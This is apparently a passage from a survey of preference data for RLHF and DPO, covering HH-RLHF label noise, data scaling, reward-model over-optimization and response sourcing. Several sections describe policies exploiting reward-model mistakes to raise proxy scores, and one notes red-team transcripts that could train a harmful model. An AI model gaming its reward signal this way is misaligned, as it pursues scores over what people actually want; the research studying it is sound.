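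Bai and colleagues made the comparisons to train reward models, while Ganguli and colleagues offer the transcripts for research on studying attacks, building classifiers that detect harmful text, and automating red teaming. They warn that someone could also use the transcripts to train a harmful model. This would be fairly easy because the workers steered each conversation towards the worse responses, which a model that imitated the transcripts would learn to write.

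The transcripts include 7,871 attacks on RLHF models. The online tranche has no harmlessness comparisons, so only the transcripts show how people attacked Anthropic's better-trained models.

Ganguli and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineers and computing, was at least ten times that. They gave the expense as one reason for publishing the data, because few other groups could afford to collect it.

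### How noisy are the labels?

Later researchers have estimated how many labels are wrong by checking whether models disagree with them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that are probably wrong.

| Dataset | Responses checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
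| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% figure probably overestimates how often workers made mistakes. Pan and colleagues checked responses one at a time, but Anthropic's workers judged them only in pairs. If both responses were poor, the worker still had to choose one, and that response may look wrongly labelled when checked alone. A good response that lost to a slightly better one may look wrongly labelled too. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response separately, so its low figure isn't directly comparable.

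*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce human labelling, found that a model's judgments differed from 25% of the HH-RLHF labels. The researchers reversed those labels, then used DPO to train one model on the original data and another on the changed data. Both beat the supervised fine-tuned model they started from, the second by a wider margin. The researchers concluded that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. That seems reasonable, although changing labels can make them easier to learn from without making them a more accurate record of what the workers preferred.

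*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the labels of the 20% of comparisons with the lowest preference strength in the data it studied, and the reward model did better on held-out comparisons.

The 25% figure matches the estimate from the agreement rate above. The two methods make different assumptions, so the match is only weak confirmation, but I don't expect the true error rate to be close to zero.

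### What happens when more labels are wrong?

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately added mistakes. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons in four datasets, trained reward models of different sizes, and measured how much of their accuracy survived. These are the results with 30% of the labels swapped:

| Reward model's starting point | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
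|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as extremely robust to noise, but the percentages overstate this robustness because they are shares of the original accuracy. If a reward model was 70% accurate before the swaps, random guessing would still keep 71% of that accuracy. Keeping 78.9% would mean being right only 55% of the time.

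Accuracy fell most on HH-RLHF for three of the four starting models. This would make sense if many of its labels were already wrong. Swapping 30% of the labels in a dataset with 25% wrong leaves 40% wrong, since some swaps correct old mistakes. If only 5% were originally wrong, the same swap would leave 32% wrong. The exception is Llama 2-Chat, but Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train it.

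Random mistakes do more damage to the size of the scores than to their order. If people prefer response A 90% of the time and 30% of labels are swapped at random, the labels will favour A in

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of cases. A reward model that learns this perfectly will still put A first, but the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as they swapped more labels. The probabilities moved faster for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other two datasets, which they took as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels might be noisier from the start. Accuracy alone would miss much of this damage, and a policy learns more slowly from scores that are close together.

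### How much does each comparison add?

Shen and colleagues also measured how different the two responses in each comparison were. They used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers (an embedding) and calculated the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had far more pairs of similar responses than the other datasets. This may be partly because its paired responses usually came from closely related models.

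Pairs of similar responses could be less useful because they give the reward model less to distinguish. To test this, the researchers trained reward models on comparisons with a similarity below 0.8 and on random samples of the same size. The less similar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Embeddings may also miss important differences, such as an oven temperature that burns the cake in one of two otherwise identical recipes.

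Much of HH-RLHF also seems redundant for this kind of training. Depending on the model, 10 to 25% of its comparisons gave over 95% of the full set's accuracy, while reaching that level took at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF. On the safety part of RewardBench, 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, although HH-RLHF was the best of the four datasets on reasoning. Shen and colleagues removed examples longer than 512 tokens, which excluded many of the longest conversations, so their results mostly concern shorter ones.

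### Does its age matter?

Researchers still use HH-RLHF, mainly to test methods. *RLTHF* used it in 2025 to study cheaper labelling, and Pan and colleagues included it in their 2026 work on noisy labels. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They looked at 100 of the most relevant papers citing the dataset's original paper. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data as a benchmark for preference training or mentioned it as background.

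The dataset's age matters less when comparing training methods. If two methods use the same old comparisons, it may still be possible to tell which is better, and the results are easier to compare with earlier work. The main risk is that newer models have already been trained on the data, as Llama 2-Chat had. Chehbouni and colleagues used older models without extensive safety training, such as GPT-2, so that they could attribute any refusals to HH-RLHF.

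The dataset's age is a bigger problem for training a new assistant. The responses came from models far weaker than current ones, and a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Some of the advice to workers is also out of date. In 2022, an assistant's claim to have looked up a flight price was false, but an assistant with a search tool can now look one up. A reward model that learned to reject all such claims might penalize a correct answer.

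## Does more preference data make a better model?

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but each further gain takes several times as much data as the last. The chat model seems to improve even more slowly, and some very large additions of data bring no improvement.

### Early results on accuracy

Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 helped about as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The trend was more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness data alone than for the mixture, and on OpenAI's summarization comparisons it followed no simple curve.

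A year later, Touvron and colleagues had more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 and found that reward model accuracy was still improving with both more data and larger reward models.

In both projects, paid annotators compared responses from the developers' own models, so the new data closely resembled the test data. Later experiments used more than ten times as many comparisons, but these came from sources largely unrelated to the chat model being trained.

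### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million StackExchange pairs. They measured the loss on twelve test sets from other sources throughout training. Whether more data helped depended on the kind of test and the model's size.

| What the test measures | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
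| Spotting answers that look good but are flawed (3 tests) | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Recognising correct answers in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following (6 tests) | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved |
| Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 preferred (3 tests) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The flawed answers in the first row include fluent responses with an inserted factual error and responses that stray from the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models score such answers too highly partly because they have been trained on too little data. If so, more data could help RLHF, because a policy can exploit these weaknesses to earn a high score.

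The second row suggests that a reward model needs a certain amount of knowledge before it can learn from votes on correctness. If it can't distinguish a working program from a broken one, a vote for the working program may only train it to favor code with comments.

The third row concerns style. People on StackExchange tend to vote for longer answers, but early in training the reward model relied on length even more than the voters did. When the better answer was longer, the model soon picked it 82% of the time, and this stayed about the same for the rest of training. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy started at only 57% and rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, which means that much of the extra data went into learning these exceptions.

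This can lower the score on a test whose judges like long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the tests with human judges. But more training data still didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation. The votes may also differ from the judges' preferences in ways nobody measured.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. With the largest reward model, results on AlpacaEval peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while results on Arena Hard improved until about 10 million. Both benchmarks use an AI judge. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's is instructed only to choose the better output, and AlpacaEval scores rose with response length. Whether the extra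 nine million pairs helped therefore depended on how the judge treated long answers.

Forum votes are more useful as preparation for purpose-made data. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets, with and without the forum votes first, and used each one to choose the best of 64 responses. These are the Arena Hard scores:

| Purpose-made data | Without forum votes | With forum votes first |
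|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

Training on the votes first helped least when there was already plenty of purpose-made data. A reward model trained on the votes and then on 7,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 100,000 comparisons without the votes. When 72-billion-parameter reward models chose among responses from a chat model of the same size, training on the votes first added at most 1.2 points.

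The three datasets in the table differ in their prompts and labellers as well as their size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of size. On one harmlessness test, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73% with HelpSteer2 to 63% with RLHFlow, which has more than a hundred times as many comparisons. The drop is more likely due to the larger dataset's content than to its size.

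Starting from forum votes also helped in Alibaba's RLHF pipeline. On the company's own tests, the gain ranged from 1.1 points on open-ended questions to 7.9 on code.

### Forty million pairs, with and without checking

Liu and colleagues tested whether more preference data helps when nobody checks the labels. Using an early version of their collection, with 16 million pairs, they trained reward models on growing amounts of data, once with the original labels and once after filtering. Models trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than those trained on the small seed dataset. With filtered data, the average benchmark score kept rising as pairs were added, and it rose most in the stage that added the most pairs.

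They also reversed the labels of pairs that the checks had rejected and added those pairs back, which improved the reward model at every stage. In the final collection, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the rejected pairs were therefore useful comparisons with the wrong response marked as chosen.

A small amount of good data was also effective. In a preliminary run, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

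The team had trained an older reward model from the same Llama 3.1 model on about 80,000 pairs. The newer version, trained on 26 million filtered pairs, did better on every benchmark, but by very different amounts:

| Test | About 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| Difficult questions with a known answer (JudgeBench) | 62.9 | 80.0 |
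| Pairs where the style favours the worse response (RM-Bench, hard) | 49.3 | 86.5 |

When the worse response had the more attractive style, the older model did no better than chance at picking the better one. The newer model picked correctly most of the time, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that reward models learn to give less weight to style only after a lot of training.

The 15-point gain on Arena votes is harder to reconcile with their results, because the forum votes didn't improve predictions of human preferences. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used mostly AI-written responses instead of forum posts. However, the two columns differ in filtering and training settings as well as size, and with so many public sources, some of the training data may closely resemble the tests. In the experiment with 12 million unchecked pairs, which is better evidence about size alone,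 more data didn't help.

The starting model can matter as much as millions of preference pairs. With the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 79.3, compared with 85.8 for one built on the Llama model of the same size. A reward model built on the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9.

### Over-optimization and the gold reward model

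To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's responses at many points in training, which would take a huge number of human judgements.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as chosen. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure whether the responses had improved.

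The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gain is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for choosing the best of $n$ responses, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

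for reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization helps at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's mistakes count against it later. Their values depend on the method and the reward model.

For example, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$, when $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2.5$. Since choosing the best of $n$ responses produces a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, reaching this peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. If better data lowered $\beta$ to 0.15, the peak gain would rise to 1.67, but reaching it would take about 180,000 responses per prompt. A developer would therefore have to optimize harder to get the full benefit of a better reward model.

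Gao and colleagues studied dataset size by keeping the proxy at 12 million parameters and varying the number of comparisons. More data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. The gains were less regular than those from making the proxy larger, and the researchers didn't find a clean formula for them.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, large proxies didn't need much less data than small ones to pass the threshold. The researchers noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the 2,000 figure may apply only to their setup.

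In this setting, the proxies benefited from more data but not from more training on the same data. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did much better.

Other ways of reducing over-optimization were less useful. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

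The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but its labels are always consistent with its own scores, so the experiment leaves out a problem that real developers have. Human labellers make mistakes, and optimizing for their choices can go wrong even if the reward model predicts those choices perfectly.

Bai and colleagues used human labels to look for over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. If the policy had really improved, the two scores should have risen together.

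The two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, which were responses it wrote during reinforcement learning. The number of human comparisons stayed the same throughout. After that point, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, because the policy was exploiting mistakes that only the first one made. Larger reward models were less vulnerable to this exploitation.

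This test can miss mistakes that both reward models share. The two halves came from the same workers and the same chat models, so if the workers liked confident answers with invented links, both reward models would learn to reward them and their scores would still agree. Over-optimization therefore probably begins before the scores separate. The test also doesn't show how much a larger dataset would have helped, since both halves were the same size.

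### The square-root-log law

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the formula for dataset size that had been missing:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The gain is the improvement in true reward over the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed. Logarithms are natural.

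The smaller of $K$ and the information in the comparisons limits how much the policy can improve. If $K$ is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned, so more comparisons won't help. Optimizing harder won't help if $K$ is already large, because the information in the comparisons is then the limit, and it may make the policy worse.

The reasoning treats a good response as the best one in a random pile. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ random responses is better than average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ when $n$ is large, and this grows very slowly:

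| Responses to choose from | Average advantage of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so a policy that picks one of those will do no better than average in expectation. Only a fraction $p$ of the compared responses will be relevant to a given prompt, which leaves the policy about $2pM$ to choose from.

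Let $Z$ be the advantage of the best relevant response over the average, or zero if none is better than average. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of the terms $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$, where $R_i$ is a response's reward and $\mu$ the average, with the sum of them all. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that gives the lowest bound leads to

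$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

The KL budget imposes a similar limit. Choosing the best of $n$ responses produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, and the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get close to these limits. It can compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and ranks them all, and then choose the best relevant one. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number, so for large $M$ this method comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. With noisy labels, the policy can rank responses by their share of wins instead, and the same law holds once there are enough comparisons.

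### What the law predicts

If $K$ isn't the limiting factor and we ignore constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.4$$

Five hundred times as much data therefore brings a gain only 40% larger. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Comparisons | Gain relative to 600 comparisons |
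|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 1.31 |
| 300,000 | 1.40 |
| 3 million | 1.53 |
| 30 million | 1.64 |

Doubling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by less than 3%. That increase could still be worthwhile for a company with millions of users, but it would be hard to detect on most benchmarks.

### How the researchers tested it

Aouad and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' approach with much larger models. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the researchers paired the responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

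For each of 128 new prompts, the same chat model wrote 8,192 responses. The researchers let each proxy choose the best of $N$ responses, increased $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. They then fitted several curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, the curves explained these shares of the variation:

| Gain grows with | Share of variation explained |
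|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they are much less decisive about the square root of the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, and slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square-root version fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. The results also held when the researchers replaced best-of-$N$ with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

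The fitted curves have a constant term as well as a slope, so the measured gains may not grow by a factor of exactly 1.4. That figure illustrates how slowly the law grows and isn't an experimental result.

The test is a limited guide for developers because the researchers used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. They also used the gold score to find the best $N$ for each proxy, which a real developer can't do. The measured gains are therefore what someone would get by stopping at exactly the best $N$.

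The larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from seeing more subjects rather than more comparisons. Adding comparisons to the same prompts might improve the model even more slowly, while using a new prompt for every comparison might improve it faster.

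The law suggests letting the KL budget grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data would justify raising $K$ by about 2.3. It doesn't give the value of $K$ itself, because the constants clearly matter and the relevant fraction $p$ is hard to measure for a real dataset. For example, choosing the best of 8,192 responses uses a budget of about 8. If constants didn't matter and every compared response were relevant to every prompt, this budget would have become the limit at about 3,000 comparisons, but the measured gains continued to grow well beyond that.

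### DPO and the Olmo 3 result

Developers who use DPO have less reason to expect steady improvement from more preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, includes a test of DPO with different numbers of preference pairs, and performance apparently didn't rise steadily as the number grew.

The developers found that the contrast between the two responses was critical. They first used better models to write the responses, but this did not improve on the data for their previous model, OLMo 2. Pairs selected for a clear difference in quality did significantly better than the old data.

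*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that a model can improve by training on pairs of weak responses, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way. The gains levelled off as the chosen responses got better, and training on some differences didn't improve the model at all. If a model has already learned the difference between careful and careless working in mathematics, another 100,000 pairs showing the same difference may add little.

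Performance can also keep improving on some tasks after gains have slowed on others. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used the same 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected responses and increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Returns diminished on tasks like those in the training data, while results on other science and coding tasks kept improving. The experiment varied the capability gap between the models, not the number of pairs, but adding pairs could have similarly uneven effects that a single average score would hide.

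DPO also ties the amount of data to the amount of optimization. In RLHF, a developer can train a better reward model on twice as many comparisons and still stop the policy at the same KL divergence. In DPO, with other settings unchanged, a pass through twice as many pairs means twice as many updates to the policy. The policy may move further from its starting model, past the point where quality peaks. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier research found the same rise and fall in quality in methods without a separate reward model. A drop in performance after adding pairs could therefore mean that the developer trained for too long, and a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$ might recover some of the lost performance.

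Benchmark scores right after DPO can also be misleading. *Olmo 3* found that controlling for length in the preference data lowered scores at that stage but produced a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed. A developer who chose the amount of data by DPO scores alone might likewise end up with a worse final model.

### How all these results can be true

A curve that follows the logarithm of the amount of data, or the square root of that logarithm, never becomes completely flat. Touvron and colleagues could therefore see no plateau after a million comparisons even if the next million would have added very little. Such a curve looks like steady progress on a graph where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the data, but nearly flat on a graph of gain against labelling cost.

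Aouad and colleagues' law also assumes that all the labels come from the same source as the true reward, with random noise at most. Their experiment met this condition because one gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Liu and colleagues' 12 million unchecked pairs came from many sources with different standards and many wrong labels, so adding them increased $M$ without adding much information about what the benchmarks measured. Fifteen million forum votes can give a very good estimate of what StackExchange users like, but that may not be what someone wants from a chatbot. Collecting more votes from the same source won't correct this difference.

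The law describes the best gain a policy can reach, but over-optimization can leave the policy with less. If a developer doubles the number of comparisons but trains the policy far past its peak, the policy may end up worse than before, even though the reward model is better.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore a poor first choice for a developer who already has several hundred thousand. Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement from reversing wrong labels in their existing data than from adding 12 million unchecked pairs.

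## Does it matter which model wrote the responses?

Which model wrote the responses matters in both RLHF and DPO. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, so it needs comparisons between responses the current policy might write. DPO trains the policy on the responses themselves, so their quality and style directly affect the policy. Models that already chat well usually gain most from comparisons of their own responses, while less developed models often gain more from other models' responses.

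### How a reward model falls behind

Suppose an early chat model refuses half of all questions about wasps' nests. Many comparisons will pair an answer with a refusal, and the reward model will learn to score answers above refusals. After some RLHF, the policy always answers. The reward model now has to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, but its training data contained few comparisons of that kind.

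Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less calibrated and easier to exploit at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training data in that range. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those scores. The reward models also did badly on some unfamiliar text. In one test about US presidential elections, they strongly preferred a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors to an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written both responses by hand, whereas the training data contained only responses written by models.

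Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses from UltraFeedback, but low accuracy on the policy's own responses, were poor at training the policy and tended to cause over-optimization.

Some methods can reduce the problem without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during RLHF and gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to write than the starting model was. This clearly improved results in summarization and chat. But reweighting can't help much if the policy writes responses unlike any in the dataset, and the method requires knowing how likely the starting model was to write each response. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's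 latest responses. This made the policy learn faster in a test of whether it answered or refused appropriately.

### Anthropic's equal-size test

The most direct solution is to collect new comparisons as the model improves. Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare the policy's responses, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data. RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, so the researchers gave workers several versions of the model at once.

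Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting online models to earlier ones, but the online models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. They trained one using about 44,000 comparisons from the base tranche, and the other using about 15,000 from each of the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. Both runs used the same settings and only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

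This is good evidence that newer responses helped, since the total amount of data was the same. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the online tranche, because the other two tranches made up two thirds of the mixture. The prompts differed as well, since each run took its RLHF prompts partly from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also warn that their group of workers changed during the project and probably got better at the task, so some of the improvement may come from better labels.

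The final reward model was less accurate on the later tranches (74%, then 70%, then 67%), but it may have learned just as much from them. If every pair in a tranche had the same score gap and the reward model were perfectly calibrated, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71. An accuracy of 67% could then be the best possible, because workers' choices between two similar responses are closer to random. The reward model also had fewer excellent responses to learn from. Bai and colleagues saw a similar fall when they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold and raised that threshold.

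### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last three batches contain 45% of the total. Touvron and colleagues wrote that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on the new kinds of response the chat model produces, so they collected comparisons of responses from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat before training the next one. They didn't test this against a model trained only on old comparisons, so Anthropic's experiment is the better evidence.

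As the models improved, annotators marked many more pairs as "negligibly better / unsure" and far fewer as "significantly better". Meta's helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate on pairs with the strongest preference and 54.7% accurate on those with the weakest. The same reward model would be about 68% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of these two kinds, but about 60% accurate if 80% of the pairs were the weakest kind. A developer who tests each new reward model on the latest batch could therefore see accuracy fall even as the reward model improves.

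Using only the latest model's responses can also cause problems. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each model on the best responses sampled from the previous version. The third version, fine-tuned only on the second version's samples, became worse at rhyming. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

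This probably happened because each version learned only from the best samples of the version before it. If the second version rarely wrote a good rhyme, the third would have had few to learn from, even if the first had rhymed well. The problem arose in fine-tuning rather than in the comparisons, but a preference dataset made only from the latest model's responses could lose variety in the same way.

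### How good must the chosen response be for DPO?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately. They ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model, made different pairs from them, and used each set to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning. These are the results with UltraFeedback prompts on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for response length:

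| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8% |
| Third best | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth best | 34.5% |
| Best | Third best | 34.2% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 2.9. Because a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, the researchers tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held about constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held constant.

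Their theory gives a reason. Suppose that, for each prompt, chosen responses come independently from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones from $\pi_l$. Given two responses $A$ and $B$, the odds that $A$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)}{\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)}$$

DPO fits these odds through the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model. The policy that minimises its loss is therefore

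$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, and the policy learns to write exactly like the chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

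This limit is much less strict at the values of $\beta$ that developers use, often between 0.03 and 0.1. Suppose that 60% of chosen responses contain a worked example, compared with 40% of rejected responses and 40% of the reference model's. With $\beta = 1$, the best solution includes one in 60% of responses. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio to the tenth power, which increases that figure to over 99.9%. Training stops well before the policy reaches this solution, but the policy can still go beyond the chosen responses.

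The researchers also studied a version of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, it reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further supervised fine-tuning.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the responses. This seems to conflict with the findings of Pan, Cai and colleagues, but both can be right. Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared existing datasets, whose labels came from different people and AI models. Pan, Cai and colleagues had one reward model rank everything, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better or worse labelling. High-quality responses are of little use if the labels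 often favor the wrong one, but when the labels are equally reliable, improving the chosen responses still helps.

A higher score for the chosen response doesn't always help either. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) had a model write six responses to each prompt. In several cases, DPO did better with two random responses than with the best and worst of the six.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

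A developer can also make preference pairs without judging any responses. In part of the data for *Olmo 3*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every rejected one. The smaller model will only occasionally give the better answer. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so the developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat data.

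The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which tested it with much weaker models. The researchers started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open chat model. In that recipe, large models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, which costs about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, even though the model that wrote the chosen responses was no better than the model being trained.

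A simpler experiment shows how DPO can take a policy beyond its examples. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. The researchers trained it on responses with two or three sections:

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
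| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |

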